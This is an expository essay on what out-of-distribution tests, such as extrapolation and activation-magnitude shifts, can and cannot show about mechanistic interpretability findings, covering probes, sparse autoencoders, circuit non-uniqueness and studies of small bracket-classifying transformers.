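# Out-of-distribution tests of interpretability findings: what extrapolation and magnitude shifts do and do not establish

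## What is being tested, and what "out of distribution" means here

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside trained neural networks and try to work out how they produce their outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, so nobody writes down the method the network uses to add two numbers or refuse a request. An interpretability finding is a claim about what some part of the network represents or computes, for example that one internal quantity represents "this text is in French" or that a dozen components do subtraction.

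An interpretability finding describes how part of a neural network works, based on a particular set of inputs. An out-of-distribution test checks whether the description still fits on other kinds of input, such as larger numbers or unfamiliar combinations, or when researchers push the network's internal quantities past their usual size. Success can suggest that the finding captures something fundamental about the network, perhaps even that the part it describes is a basic unit of the network's computation. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on what the test changed, what the change is measured against, and what "basic" means.

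### Features, probes, autoencoders, circuits

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. We can treat this list as a vector, so each input corresponds to a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads from a shared running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

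A feature is a property that the network represents, and the usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this hypothesis into the claims that concepts combine by vector addition and that a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4), the feature's strength is the projection of the activation onto the direction, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. An activation of (6, 8) would give 10. If length represents intensity, it makes sense to ask what happens when the length is unusual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists representations that no single direction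 describes well.

The simplest way to look for a known concept is with a linear probe. The researcher collects activations on labelled inputs (French, not French) and fits a linear classifier to predict the label. The classifier's weights are a candidate direction for the concept. A good fit shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

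Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when they have no list of concepts to start with. An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the directions d come from a learned dictionary with far more entries than h has dimensions, and nearly all the weights z are zero on any one input. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the amount of activity among the weights. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. To name a latent, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guess what they have in common.

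Probes and SAEs describe what the network represents at one place, while a circuit describes a process. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on given inputs.

To find out whether part of a model matters, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they replace its activation with zero or an average and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace it with the activation from another run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is" while the experimenter inserts an activation from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched part carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. But the experiment cannot detect anything the prompts share,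 including the fact that the answer is a city. The choice of inputs therefore limits what the experiment can find.

### Relative to which inputs?

Other methods show the same dependence on inputs. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early transformer language model, in which human annotators interpreted a direction by reading the text that activated it most strongly. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the text came from. Circuits have a milder version of the problem. A circuit that matches the network well on average over a task can match it poorly on any individual prompt.

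The *discovery distribution* consists of the inputs on which researchers made a finding. It may be very narrow, perhaps a single sentence template filled in with different names. Some methods use labelled interventions to learn where in a network a variable is located. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that the variable may exist only on the narrow inputs used to find it. This worry grows as the search methods become more powerful, because they can also overfit more. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, adds that explanations validated only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding, and proposes out-of-domain tests as a natural stress test.

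"Out of distribution" is relative to a reference distribution, and there are at least three: the model's training data, the discovery distribution, and the data used to train the probe or SAE. An input can lie inside one and outside another. Suppose a model learned to add numbers up to 999, researchers found a circuit on numbers up to 99, and they fitted a probe on numbers up to 499. An input of 150 is out of distribution only for the circuit finding. An input of 700 is out of distribution for the circuit finding and the probe, but not for the model. An input of 1,500 is out of distribution for all three, which makes a failure there much harder to interpret than one at 150.

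Real studies have the same structure. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. The SAEs were trained only on activations from text, so activations from images were far outside their training data, even though the model was already familiar with images. Features still carried over to images, though the paper calls this observation very preliminary. In an opposite case, summarised by Sharkey and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. A researcher with only the first kind of SAE might have concluded that the model does not represent refusal.

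The model's own training data is the hardest reference to apply, because developers of large commercial models rarely publish it in full. An outsider who claims that a prompt is "out of distribution for the model" is therefore often guessing.

### Kinds of shift

Under the broad formal definition in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, test data is out of distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs differs between training and test. The survey distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct output does not. Testing an adder on larger numbers is a covariate shift, since the rule of addition stays the same. Testing it only on numbers from 90 to 99 after training on 0 to 99 is also a covariate shift, so it counts as out of distribution even though every test number is within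 the training range. *Contextures* (2025) uses the term subpopulation shift for cases like this, where the new distribution includes only inputs that the old one covered. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, in its field, the label alone does not determine what changed.

For interpretability findings four changes matter most.

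An extrapolation test uses inputs beyond the range that the reference distribution covers. For example, the model has added numbers up to 99 and the test uses 150, or the training sequences had at most 20 symbols and the test sequences have 40.

Recombination changes which previously seen factors occur together. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) with three hidden variables, the training data includes cases where z₁ and z₂ are active together, such as (1, 1, 0), and cases where z₂ and z₃ are, such as (0, 1, 1). The test uses (1, 0, 1), which pairs z₁ with z₃ for the first time. Even SAEs with full supervision failed to reconstruct this combination, while sparse coding, which searches for suitable dictionary entries afresh on each input, recovered all the variables.

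An input-magnitude shift changes the size of the numbers given to the model, such as changing 12 + 30 to 24 + 60. If the model was trained on numbers up to 99, this change involves no extrapolation. Multiplying by ten to get 120 + 300 is both a magnitude shift and an extrapolation, and many published tests combine the two in this way.

An activation-magnitude shift changes the length of a vector inside the model. Scaling (3, 4) by ten gives (30, 40), which has the same direction but a length of 50 instead of 5. An experimenter can make this change without altering the input, or an unusual input can cause it. A larger input need not produce a larger activation. A language model receives a number as tokens, chunks of text that each have a learned vector, and the vectors for 900 need not be longer than the vector for 9. When an experimenter scales an activation, whether the result is out of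 distribution depends on the usual range of activations at that place in the network. Sharkey and colleagues note that perturbation methods can push a model off its training distribution and produce unusual behaviour, so a strange output after a large rescaling may reflect the perturbation more than the feature.

### An adder tested at 150

Suppose a model has only ever added pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A researcher fits a probe on a middle layer and finds a direction along which the reading matches the first number, so it is 20 when that number is 20 and 80 when it is 80. A second direction does the same for the second number. The researcher describes the model as storing each number as a length and adding the two lengths in later layers, then tests this description on 150 + 20. The model outputs 119 instead of 170. It has produced 170 before, for instance for 99 + 71, so only the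 input is new.

The model's behaviour has failed here, but the output alone does not show whether the mechanism that produces the behaviour, the researcher's description of that mechanism, and the tool the researcher uses to examine it have each held or failed.

- The stored length may stop growing at 99. Later layers then add 99 and 20 exactly as described, and the half of the description that concerns addition survives.
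- The model may never have added anything. There are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 training pairs, few enough to memorise, and a network that answers from the nearest memorised pair, (99, 20), also outputs 119. In this case the mechanism works at 150 just as it worked at 80. The description was wrong from the start, even though it fitted all 10,000 pairs.
- The stored lengths may be correct, 150 and 20, with the fault in the last layers, which turn the sum into digits. The description of the middle layer then holds at 150.

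Suppose the probe gives 99 when the input is 150. This could happen because the length stops growing, or because the representation continues past 99 in a slightly different direction, which the probe does not measure because the researcher fitted it on numbers up to 99. In the second case, the activations could still distinguish 150 from 99.

A wrong answer can also support a researcher's description of the model. If the description was "the stored length stops at 99", the researcher would have predicted the wrong answer, 119. A model that correctly answers 170 may have used a different method from the one it uses below 100, in which case the description fails even though the behaviour holds.

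These separations also occur outside toy examples. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports attention patterns (the weights by which a transformer moves information between positions) that predicted how models would generalise to new inputs, even where causal analysis suggested that the same patterns suppressed the behaviour in question. An observation can therefore predict behaviour well without correctly explaining its cause. An example involving the tool comes from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which compares two ways of detecting image classes in Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, from the same original representation. A supervised linear classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE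 features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. The comparison favours the classifier, which had more supervision and was scored on data it had already seen. Still, a linear method could read information in the representation that the SAE features partly missed.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) gives related but separate definitions of out-of-distribution data, predictions and explanations. Explanations are out of distribution when an explanation method's outputs have a different distribution on new data than on the training data. Such a shift is a useful warning sign, but the new explanations may correctly describe a computation that has changed. Explanations may also be wrong on both datasets even when their distribution stays the same.

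### What "fundamental primitive" could mean

Even if the adder's direction for the first number passes every test anyone runs, calling it a fundamental primitive of the model (a basic unit of its computation) could mean any of four things.

An interpretability finding could mean that the model uses the feature, and the evidence for this comes from interventions. Barez and colleagues ask whether removing a feature removes the corresponding concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour (sufficiency), and whether the effect is confined to that concept (specificity).

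It could mean that the feature is indivisible, but this does not follow from the model using it. If the adder stores the tens digit t along one direction and the units digit s along another, a linear probe can still find a direction whose reading is 10t + s. The reading will track the number faithfully, but the direction is a composite of two simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found composites of this general sort in practice. They trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first and found that latents of larger SAEs often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

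A stronger reading is that the feature is unique, so every sound method applied to this model would arrive at it. SAEs do poorly by this standard. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features stay the same, and that frequent and semantically clear features are the most stable. They similarly argue that successfully steering a model towards or away from refusal with a direction in the residual stream does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. Identifiability is the problem of whether data and assumptions single out one answer.

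Finally, it could mean that the feature is universal, so that other models share it, or that it reflects a division in the world that any competent system would have to find. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) is about the first version, specifically the respects in which a claim about one language model could be expected to hold for another. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the encodings converge too. They find the weak form better supported. Modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) gives reason for caution about the second version. A person might do it with simple carries, but the small transformer in the case that Sharkey and colleagues cite had learned a strategy based on Fourier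 transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

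## What a passed test can prove in principle

A passed test supports a claim only as far as a pass would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a researcher gives some claim about a feature a 0.3 chance of being true, and true claims of this kind pass the test 95% of the time. Write q for the rate at which false claims pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is true after a pass is

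(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × q).

If q is 0.6, this comes to 0.285 / 0.705, or about 0.40. If q is 0.05, it is 0.285 / 0.320, or about 0.89. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same test result should leave the researcher doubtful in the first case and fairly confident in the second.

Lenient tests still have uses. With q at 0.6, a failure would cut the chance from 0.3 to about 0.05. Independent passes also add up, though it takes about seven at q = 0.6 to provide as much evidence as one at q = 0.05. Independence is hard to get. For example, testing the adder from the previous section on 150 + 20 and then on 151 + 20 is close to running one test twice.

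The value of q depends on the rival explanations. A correct answer of 170 to 150 + 20 is strong evidence that the adder computes sums instead of looking up memorised pairs, because looking up the nearest pair gives 119. It is weak evidence that the adder stores the first number as one indivisible quantity, because a model that stores tens and units along separate directions could also answer 170.

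Researchers can estimate q by running their test where they know the claim is false. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites two discouraging results of this kind. Probes can fit randomly assigned labels, and automatically written descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

### Functions that agree until the data run out

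A good fit inside a range is weak evidence for any claim about what happens outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sin(x) and a polynomial that approximates it, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. Between −π and π the two never differ by more than about 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

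They trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. When the network received x itself, its average error was 0.3% of the target's average size inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network that received sin x and cos x instead had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The training errors did not show which network would extrapolate. Outside the training range, the network that received x levelled off into a curve that matched neither sin(x) nor the polynomial.

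For any finite range, infinitely many functions agree as closely as one likes inside it and differ without limit beyond it. Aguilar and colleagues also prove a version for noisy data. If two functions typically differ by ε inside the range, and n measurements of one of them have noise of standard deviation σ, then no method that uses only these measurements can identify the measured function, whichever of the two it is, with probability above Φ(√n ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, the limit is about 0.60, not much above the 0.50 from random guessing.

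This limit matters little when noise is low, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge about their own sine experiments. With exact data, even a gap of 0.007 is enough to tell the functions apart. But the standard practice of cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to score each candidate, selected the sine and cosine representation in only 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. Scoring the candidates on points just outside the training range selected sine and cosine every time.

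A small extrapolation test can tell rivals apart when a lot of data inside the range does not, provided their predictions diverge soon after the boundary. But passing the test only extends the tested range, and a network that succeeds up to 3π may still fail at 5π. In another of their experiments, on a periodic benchmark, a representation with its frequency wrong by 10% had a slightly lower error than the exact one inside the range (0.004 against 0.008), but about thirty times the error outside it (0.258 against 0.008).

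Aguilar and colleagues use "identifiability" for this problem of how behaviour continues beyond the data. They make no claim about recovering hidden factors, which would remain a problem even if we knew the network's behaviour on every possible input.

### Descriptions that agree everywhere

Suppose a network has a hidden state h, and a researcher describes it as h = Az. The entries of z are the proposed features and the columns of A are their directions. The output is linear in h, so y = wᵀh = wᵀAz. Now take any invertible matrix R and define z′ = Rz and A′ = AR⁻¹. Then

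A′z′ = AR⁻¹Rz = Az = h.

Both descriptions give the same hidden state, and therefore the same output, on every input. The derivation does not depend on the size of z, so it also holds for inputs a thousand times larger than any in training.

For an adder with z = (a, b) and y = a + b, one choice of R gives z′ = (a + b, a − b). Under z, the network stores the two numbers and adds them at the output, while under z′ it has already stored the total, along with a difference that the output ignores. On 12 + 30, the two descriptions assign the hidden state the values (12, 30) and (42, −18), and both predict 42. On 1,500 + 20, they assign (1,500, 20) and (1,520, 1,480), and both predict 1,520. Because their predictions match on every input, both pass when the network adds correctly and fail when it doesn't, so extrapolation cannot favour z over z′.

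The two descriptions would agree even with a nonlinear output, because any later computation that receives the same h returns the same result. Linearity matters because it makes both descriptions equally simple. With a nonlinear output, one may be simpler, which could be a reason to prefer it, but testing larger numbers cannot provide that reason.

Joshi and colleagues make the same argument about autoencoders. The encoder computes the latents, and the decoder reconstructs the input from them. If we add any invertible function after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder, the reconstruction error stays the same, even if the function is nonlinear. So if one solution has separate latents for speech and music, another solution with the same reconstruction error can mix speech and music in both latents.

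### Assumptions that break the tie

Choosing between (a, b) and (a + b, a − b) requires an assumption about features. Three common assumptions are that features are sparse, that they vary independently, and that they are linked to interventions on single factors.

Under sparsity, which SAEs assume, z might usually take values like (3, 0) or (0, 5). The same R turns these into (3, 3) and (5, −5), which have twice as many active entries, so a preference for fewer active entries selects z. Sparsity does not determine the order or scale of the entries, because (0, 3) and (30, 0) are just as sparse as (3, 0). It would not help with the adder, since both of its numbers are almost always above zero. Joshi and colleagues also warn that several sparse descriptions can have similar training losses, so a low loss does not single one out. The existing guarantees require enough variation in the data.

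If the adder's training pairs cover every combination of numbers from 0 to 99 equally often, the first number gives no information about the second. The total and the difference are not independent, because a total of 198 is possible only when the difference is 0. A preference for independent coordinates therefore selects (a, b), again up to order and scale. This argument fails for normally distributed factors with equal spread, because rotating them gives new factors that are also independent. It fails more generally when the map from factors to activations can be any nonlinear function, as Joshi and colleagues note, citing earlier impossibility results.

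The remaining assumption is that changing one factor in the world should change one feature. If an experimenter changes 12 + 30 to 13 + 30, the description (a, b) changes in one coordinate, while (a + b, a − b) changes in both. *Position* gives the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under stated conditions, these autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them.

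Under all three assumptions, varied inputs help much more than extreme ones. If we assume that a network organises its computation around factors that people can change one at a time, a single pair of ordinary sums that differ in one number separates the two descriptions of the adder better than a sum in the millions. That assumption may be false for a given network. Even if a feature is uniquely recovered, the model may never use it, as Joshi and colleagues point out about their own example.

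### Tests passed by construction

Some tests have a q of 1 because the network's architecture fixes the outcome. Take a network whose layers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and have no biases (constants added at each layer). With two layers, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Multiplying a number by a positive c never changes its sign, so ReLU(cu) = c ReLU(u). Therefore

f(cx) = W₂ ReLU(cW₁x) = c W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = c f(x),

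and the same step works through any number of layers.

Suppose a researcher suspects that such a network has learned a proper feature for magnitude, and tests this by multiplying the inputs by ten. The output grows exactly tenfold, but it would have done so with random weights too. If the network wrongly outputs 40 for 12 + 30, it will output 400 for 120 + 300 and pass the scaling test while getting both sums wrong. The network is certain to pass whether or not the hypothesis is true, so by Bayes' rule, if the researcher gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.3 before the test, it stays at 0.3 afterward.

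A network with biases can fail this test. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) is 1 at x = 1 but 19 rather than 10 at x = 10. Biases matter less as inputs grow, so a more extreme scaling test can be easier to pass. Between x = 1,000 and x = 10,000, the output of the same function rises from 1,999 to 19,999, which is very nearly tenfold.

Preprocessing can guarantee an outcome in the same way. If a pipeline divides every input vector by its length before passing it on, then f(cx) = f(x) whatever the network has learned. The sine experiment of Aguilar and colleagues is a subtler case. A network that receives only sin x and cos x gets identical inputs for x and x + 2π, so its output repeats with period 2π whatever its weights are. The network's low error beyond the training range shows that the researchers supplied a suitable representation and that the network fitted the sine well within one period, but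 not that it discovered periodicity. Normalisation inside transformers creates a related problem for experiments that rescale activations.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

The change-of-basis argument concerns descriptions with no restriction on R. Mechanistic interpretability has stricter criteria. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these criteria leave a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit.

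One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, they then searched for interpretations, which assign a logic gate to every neuron consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

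The same neuron can be interpreted as two different logic gates, depending on which activations a researcher counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is high when both inputs are 0, medium when one of them is 1, and low when both are 1. The neuron is a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) if high and medium both count as 1, and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) if only high does. In a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 consistent interpretations of a single circuit, and its first hidden neuron is NAND in some and NOR in others.

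They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tested this causally by patching activations from one run into another, making the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checking whether the outputs matched. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings (after removing redundant ones) that matched every time, including some for each algorithm.

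As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. They also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, which is another reason to ask how easily a false claim would pass.

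XOR has only four inputs, and these explanations passed on all of them. Intermediate inputs such as 0.5 might distinguish some of the 85 circuits, whose outputs could differ there. But one circuit's outputs on those inputs would not distinguish its 24 interpretations, because they all interpret the same neurons and weights.

The distinction between explanations that differ on some inputs and explanations that agree on all of them also matters for language models, where the evidence is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits with identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If the functions are identical, new prompts cannot help to choose between the circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so a well-chosen prompt might rule some of them out. *Are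 Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The toy result therefore seems to carry over in part, though probably not with numbers like 910,000 for every behaviour.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

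Researchers often support one kind of claim with a different kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues classify claims and evidence using Pearl's causal ladder, which has levels for association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is refusal.

A probe that predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request shows only an association, namely that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, this intervention supports a causal claim about the prompts and intervention tested. It does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect holds for new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim is about one particular run, for example that the model would have refused a prompt that got past its refusal if a certain activation had been different.

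Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims need a structural model of what stays fixed when the activation changes, and that activation patching does not provide one. This requirement seems too strict for some cases. A network with its randomness switched off is a complete causal model of its own activations, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and observe the result. Their objection is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts. A researcher cannot justify the claim "If the model had considered this request harmful, it would have refused" without knowing which change to the activations corresponds to considering the request harmful and to nothing else.

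Passing an out-of-distribution test shows that a finding holds on more inputs, but doesn't move it to a higher level of the causal ladder, which runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals. A probe that still works on new prompts still shows only an association, and patching that still works on them is still evidence about that intervention. The conference abstract of *Position* comes closer to treating generalisation as a separate level, since it describes counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". Under that wording, an out-of-distribution test could check a counterfactual claim directly, but only for the examples in the test.

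Even evidence at the right level may fit more than one answer. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap. The 85 circuits are a good example, because they all pass the test for reproducing the behaviour and the test can't distinguish between them any further. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method supported. Language models did most of the rating, and the result depends on how the audit treats verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. The audit is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

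### Is prediction enough?

One could reply that none of this matters if the explanation predicts what the model will do. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. They acknowledge that someone with practical goals may not need a unique explanation. The pragmatic approach that *Position* attributes to Neel Nanda and colleagues judges interpretability work by its success on well-chosen proxy tasks rather than by whether it has found the model's true features.

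Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point to steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour) that become miscalibrated out of distribution, and to probes that fail under distribution shift. With an identifiability result, researchers would at least know which assumption to check and what to expect if that assumption fails.

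I think *Position* has the stronger argument when rival explanations agree on the tests so far but disagree on inputs the model will meet later, as the sine and the polynomial do. In that case, "it predicts well" is true only of past inputs. But when rivals agree on every input and every intervention, as (a, b) and (a + b, a − b) do, someone who only wants to predict and control the model loses nothing by picking either. *Position* effectively accepts this, because identifiability in its sense singles out a class of equivalent explanations, never one member of the class.

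How narrow the class needs to be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a binary classifier needs only a representation that preserves linear separability, that steering may need only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, and that editing individual facts needs the individual features. So a pragmatist can often do without uniqueness, but cannot then call the chosen features the model's real building blocks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states that realists, who hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, need evidence that singles it out. Preferring the simplest explanation will not always single out one algorithm, since the paper has an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations.

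### Which readings of "fundamental primitive" a test can reach

The four readings from the previous section (used, indivisible, unique and universal) fare quite differently.

Out-of-distribution tests that include an intervention bear most directly on whether the model *uses* a feature. Suppose the probe on the adder reads 150 when the first number is 150. A researcher then copies the part of the activation along the probe's direction from a run on 150 + 20 into a run on 30 + 20. If the answer changes from 50 to 170, the model's later layers use that direction even for a number outside the training range. The result still depends on the choice of intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with resampled ones gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

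A test can refute the claim that a feature is *indivisible* much more easily than it can support it. The adder's composite reading of tens and units can be right for every number anyone tries, however large, even if the feature has parts. A better test tries to change one part without the other. The researcher could copy only the suspected tens component from a run on 83 into a run on 27 and see whether the model then behaves as if the number were 87. If it does, the feature has parts, but if not, the researcher may have chosen the wrong split. New combinations of inputs are useful for the same reason, since two properties that always occurred together in the discovery distribution may occur separately in them.

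Extrapolation can help show that a finding is *unique* only by eliminating rivals that behave differently on the new inputs. It may eliminate many of them, which is real progress, but it cannot eliminate a rival that differs only by a change of basis. The result therefore still depends on whatever assumption the researcher used to choose the basis. SAE dictionaries are unstable across random seeds, which suggests that in practice the usual assumptions do not fully determine the basis.

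A test on a single model provides little evidence that a feature is universal, whatever inputs the test uses. To test universality, researchers have to look for the same feature in networks with other seeds, architectures and training data. Even if all these networks extrapolate correctly, they may not share the feature, because networks can solve the same task in different ways, as the two known algorithms for modular addition illustrate.

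## Populations of small models that agree in training and differ outside it

Networks that solve a task differently can still give the same answers on all their training data. To study the differences, researchers train many small models on data that two rules fit equally well, sometimes changing only the random seed between runs. They then test the models on inputs where the rules give different answers, and each model's outputs indicate which rule it follows there. If some models follow one rule and some follow the other, researchers can also check whether anything observable inside a model on ordinary inputs predicts its behavior on the unusual ones.

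### Counting brackets or nesting them

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, by Victoria Li, Jenny Kaufmann and colleagues, uses a task in which a small transformer labels strings of round brackets True or False. Under the counting rule, a string is True if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

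| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | training |
| `()))` | False | False | training |
| `())(` | True | False | test only |

The test strings are no longer than the training strings, but they are out of distribution because they recombine two properties that never occur together in training. Some training strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and in others the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at some point, reading from left to right.

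Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer (units that each compute their own set of attention weights), and three strengths of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They trained each combination 15 times, using five random initialisations and three orderings of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data.

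The models disagreed widely on the 1,000 test strings. Li and colleagues scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that always counts gets 0% and one that always nests gets 100%. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of them had a single layer. Another 28 scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers, but only three of them followed the nesting rule without exception. In the most extreme cases, changing just the initialisation or the data order moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

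A plot of the models by the similarity of their test answers showed a third group that neither rule explains. These 18 one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, answered True if a string began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one. They can't be using this heuristic on ordinary strings, because it would mislabel half of the False ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the finished model overrides only on familiar strings. In support of this, other one-layer models seemed to go through the same phase before they settled on counting, and no model trained with weight decay kept the heuristic.

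These 18 models complicate out-of-distribution tests of interpretability findings. A researcher could correctly describe how such a model labels ordinary strings, but the description would fail on the test strings because a different part of the model determines the labels there. The average score is also misleading. About 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket, so the heuristic scores about 55%, which looks close to random guessing even though the models follow a definite rule.

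A score of 100% is also weaker evidence for nesting than a score of 0% is for counting. Every test string is False under the nesting rule, so a model that counts brackets but answers False to anything unfamiliar would also score 100%. This is unavoidable because no string is True under the nesting rule and False under the counting rule. Li and colleagues report that models tended to answer False on the test strings at the start of training, probably because the False examples they had seen were much more varied than the True ones.

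### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Nesting depends on depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. In `())(` the depth goes 1, 0, −1, 0, and the −1 breaks the nesting rule. Li and colleagues looked at the attention weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They say that a head tracks depth on a string if a single cut-off separates the positions with negative depth from the rest. For example, every negative position might get a weight of at least 0.2 and every other position less, or the reverse. A head is *hierarchical* if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

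Nearly all models with hierarchical heads had violation-detecting heads, sign-matching heads, or both. Violation-detecting heads attend more to positions with negative depth. Sign-matching heads attend more to those positions if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the others if it doesn't. On `()))`, where the depths are 1, 0, −1, −2, both types attend mainly to the last two brackets. On `())(`, a violation-detecting head attends to the third bracket and a sign-matching head to the other three.

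Of the heads that were hierarchical on strings like those in training, 77% were still hierarchical on the test strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation detectors on the test strings, but no violation detector became a sign-matching head. So a description such as "this head matches the sign of the final depth" can be accurate on the distribution where it was discovered and wrong just outside it.

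Even so, these heads predicted behaviour well. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on training strings scored above 50% on the test strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, since about a third of the models that scored above 50% had none.

Li and colleagues then made predictions for held-out models. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing. They compared the hierarchical heads with two other predictors, one based on five simple attention statistics and the other on the model's depth, width and weight decay.

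| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay strongly influence which rule a model learns, so looking inside a new model adds little if we have already seen models with the same settings. But when the earlier models didn't include that combination of depth and weight decay, the settings are almost useless for predicting the rule, while attention patterns still help.

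The five statistics in the table predict slightly better than the hierarchical heads do, which complicates the case for interpretation. They include the average position of the attention within the string and the size of the largest weight, and none of them refers to depth or nesting. Attention clearly carries information about the rule, but looking for hierarchical heads adds no accuracy over these cruder measurements. The advantage of using hierarchical heads is that a person can explain why they should work.

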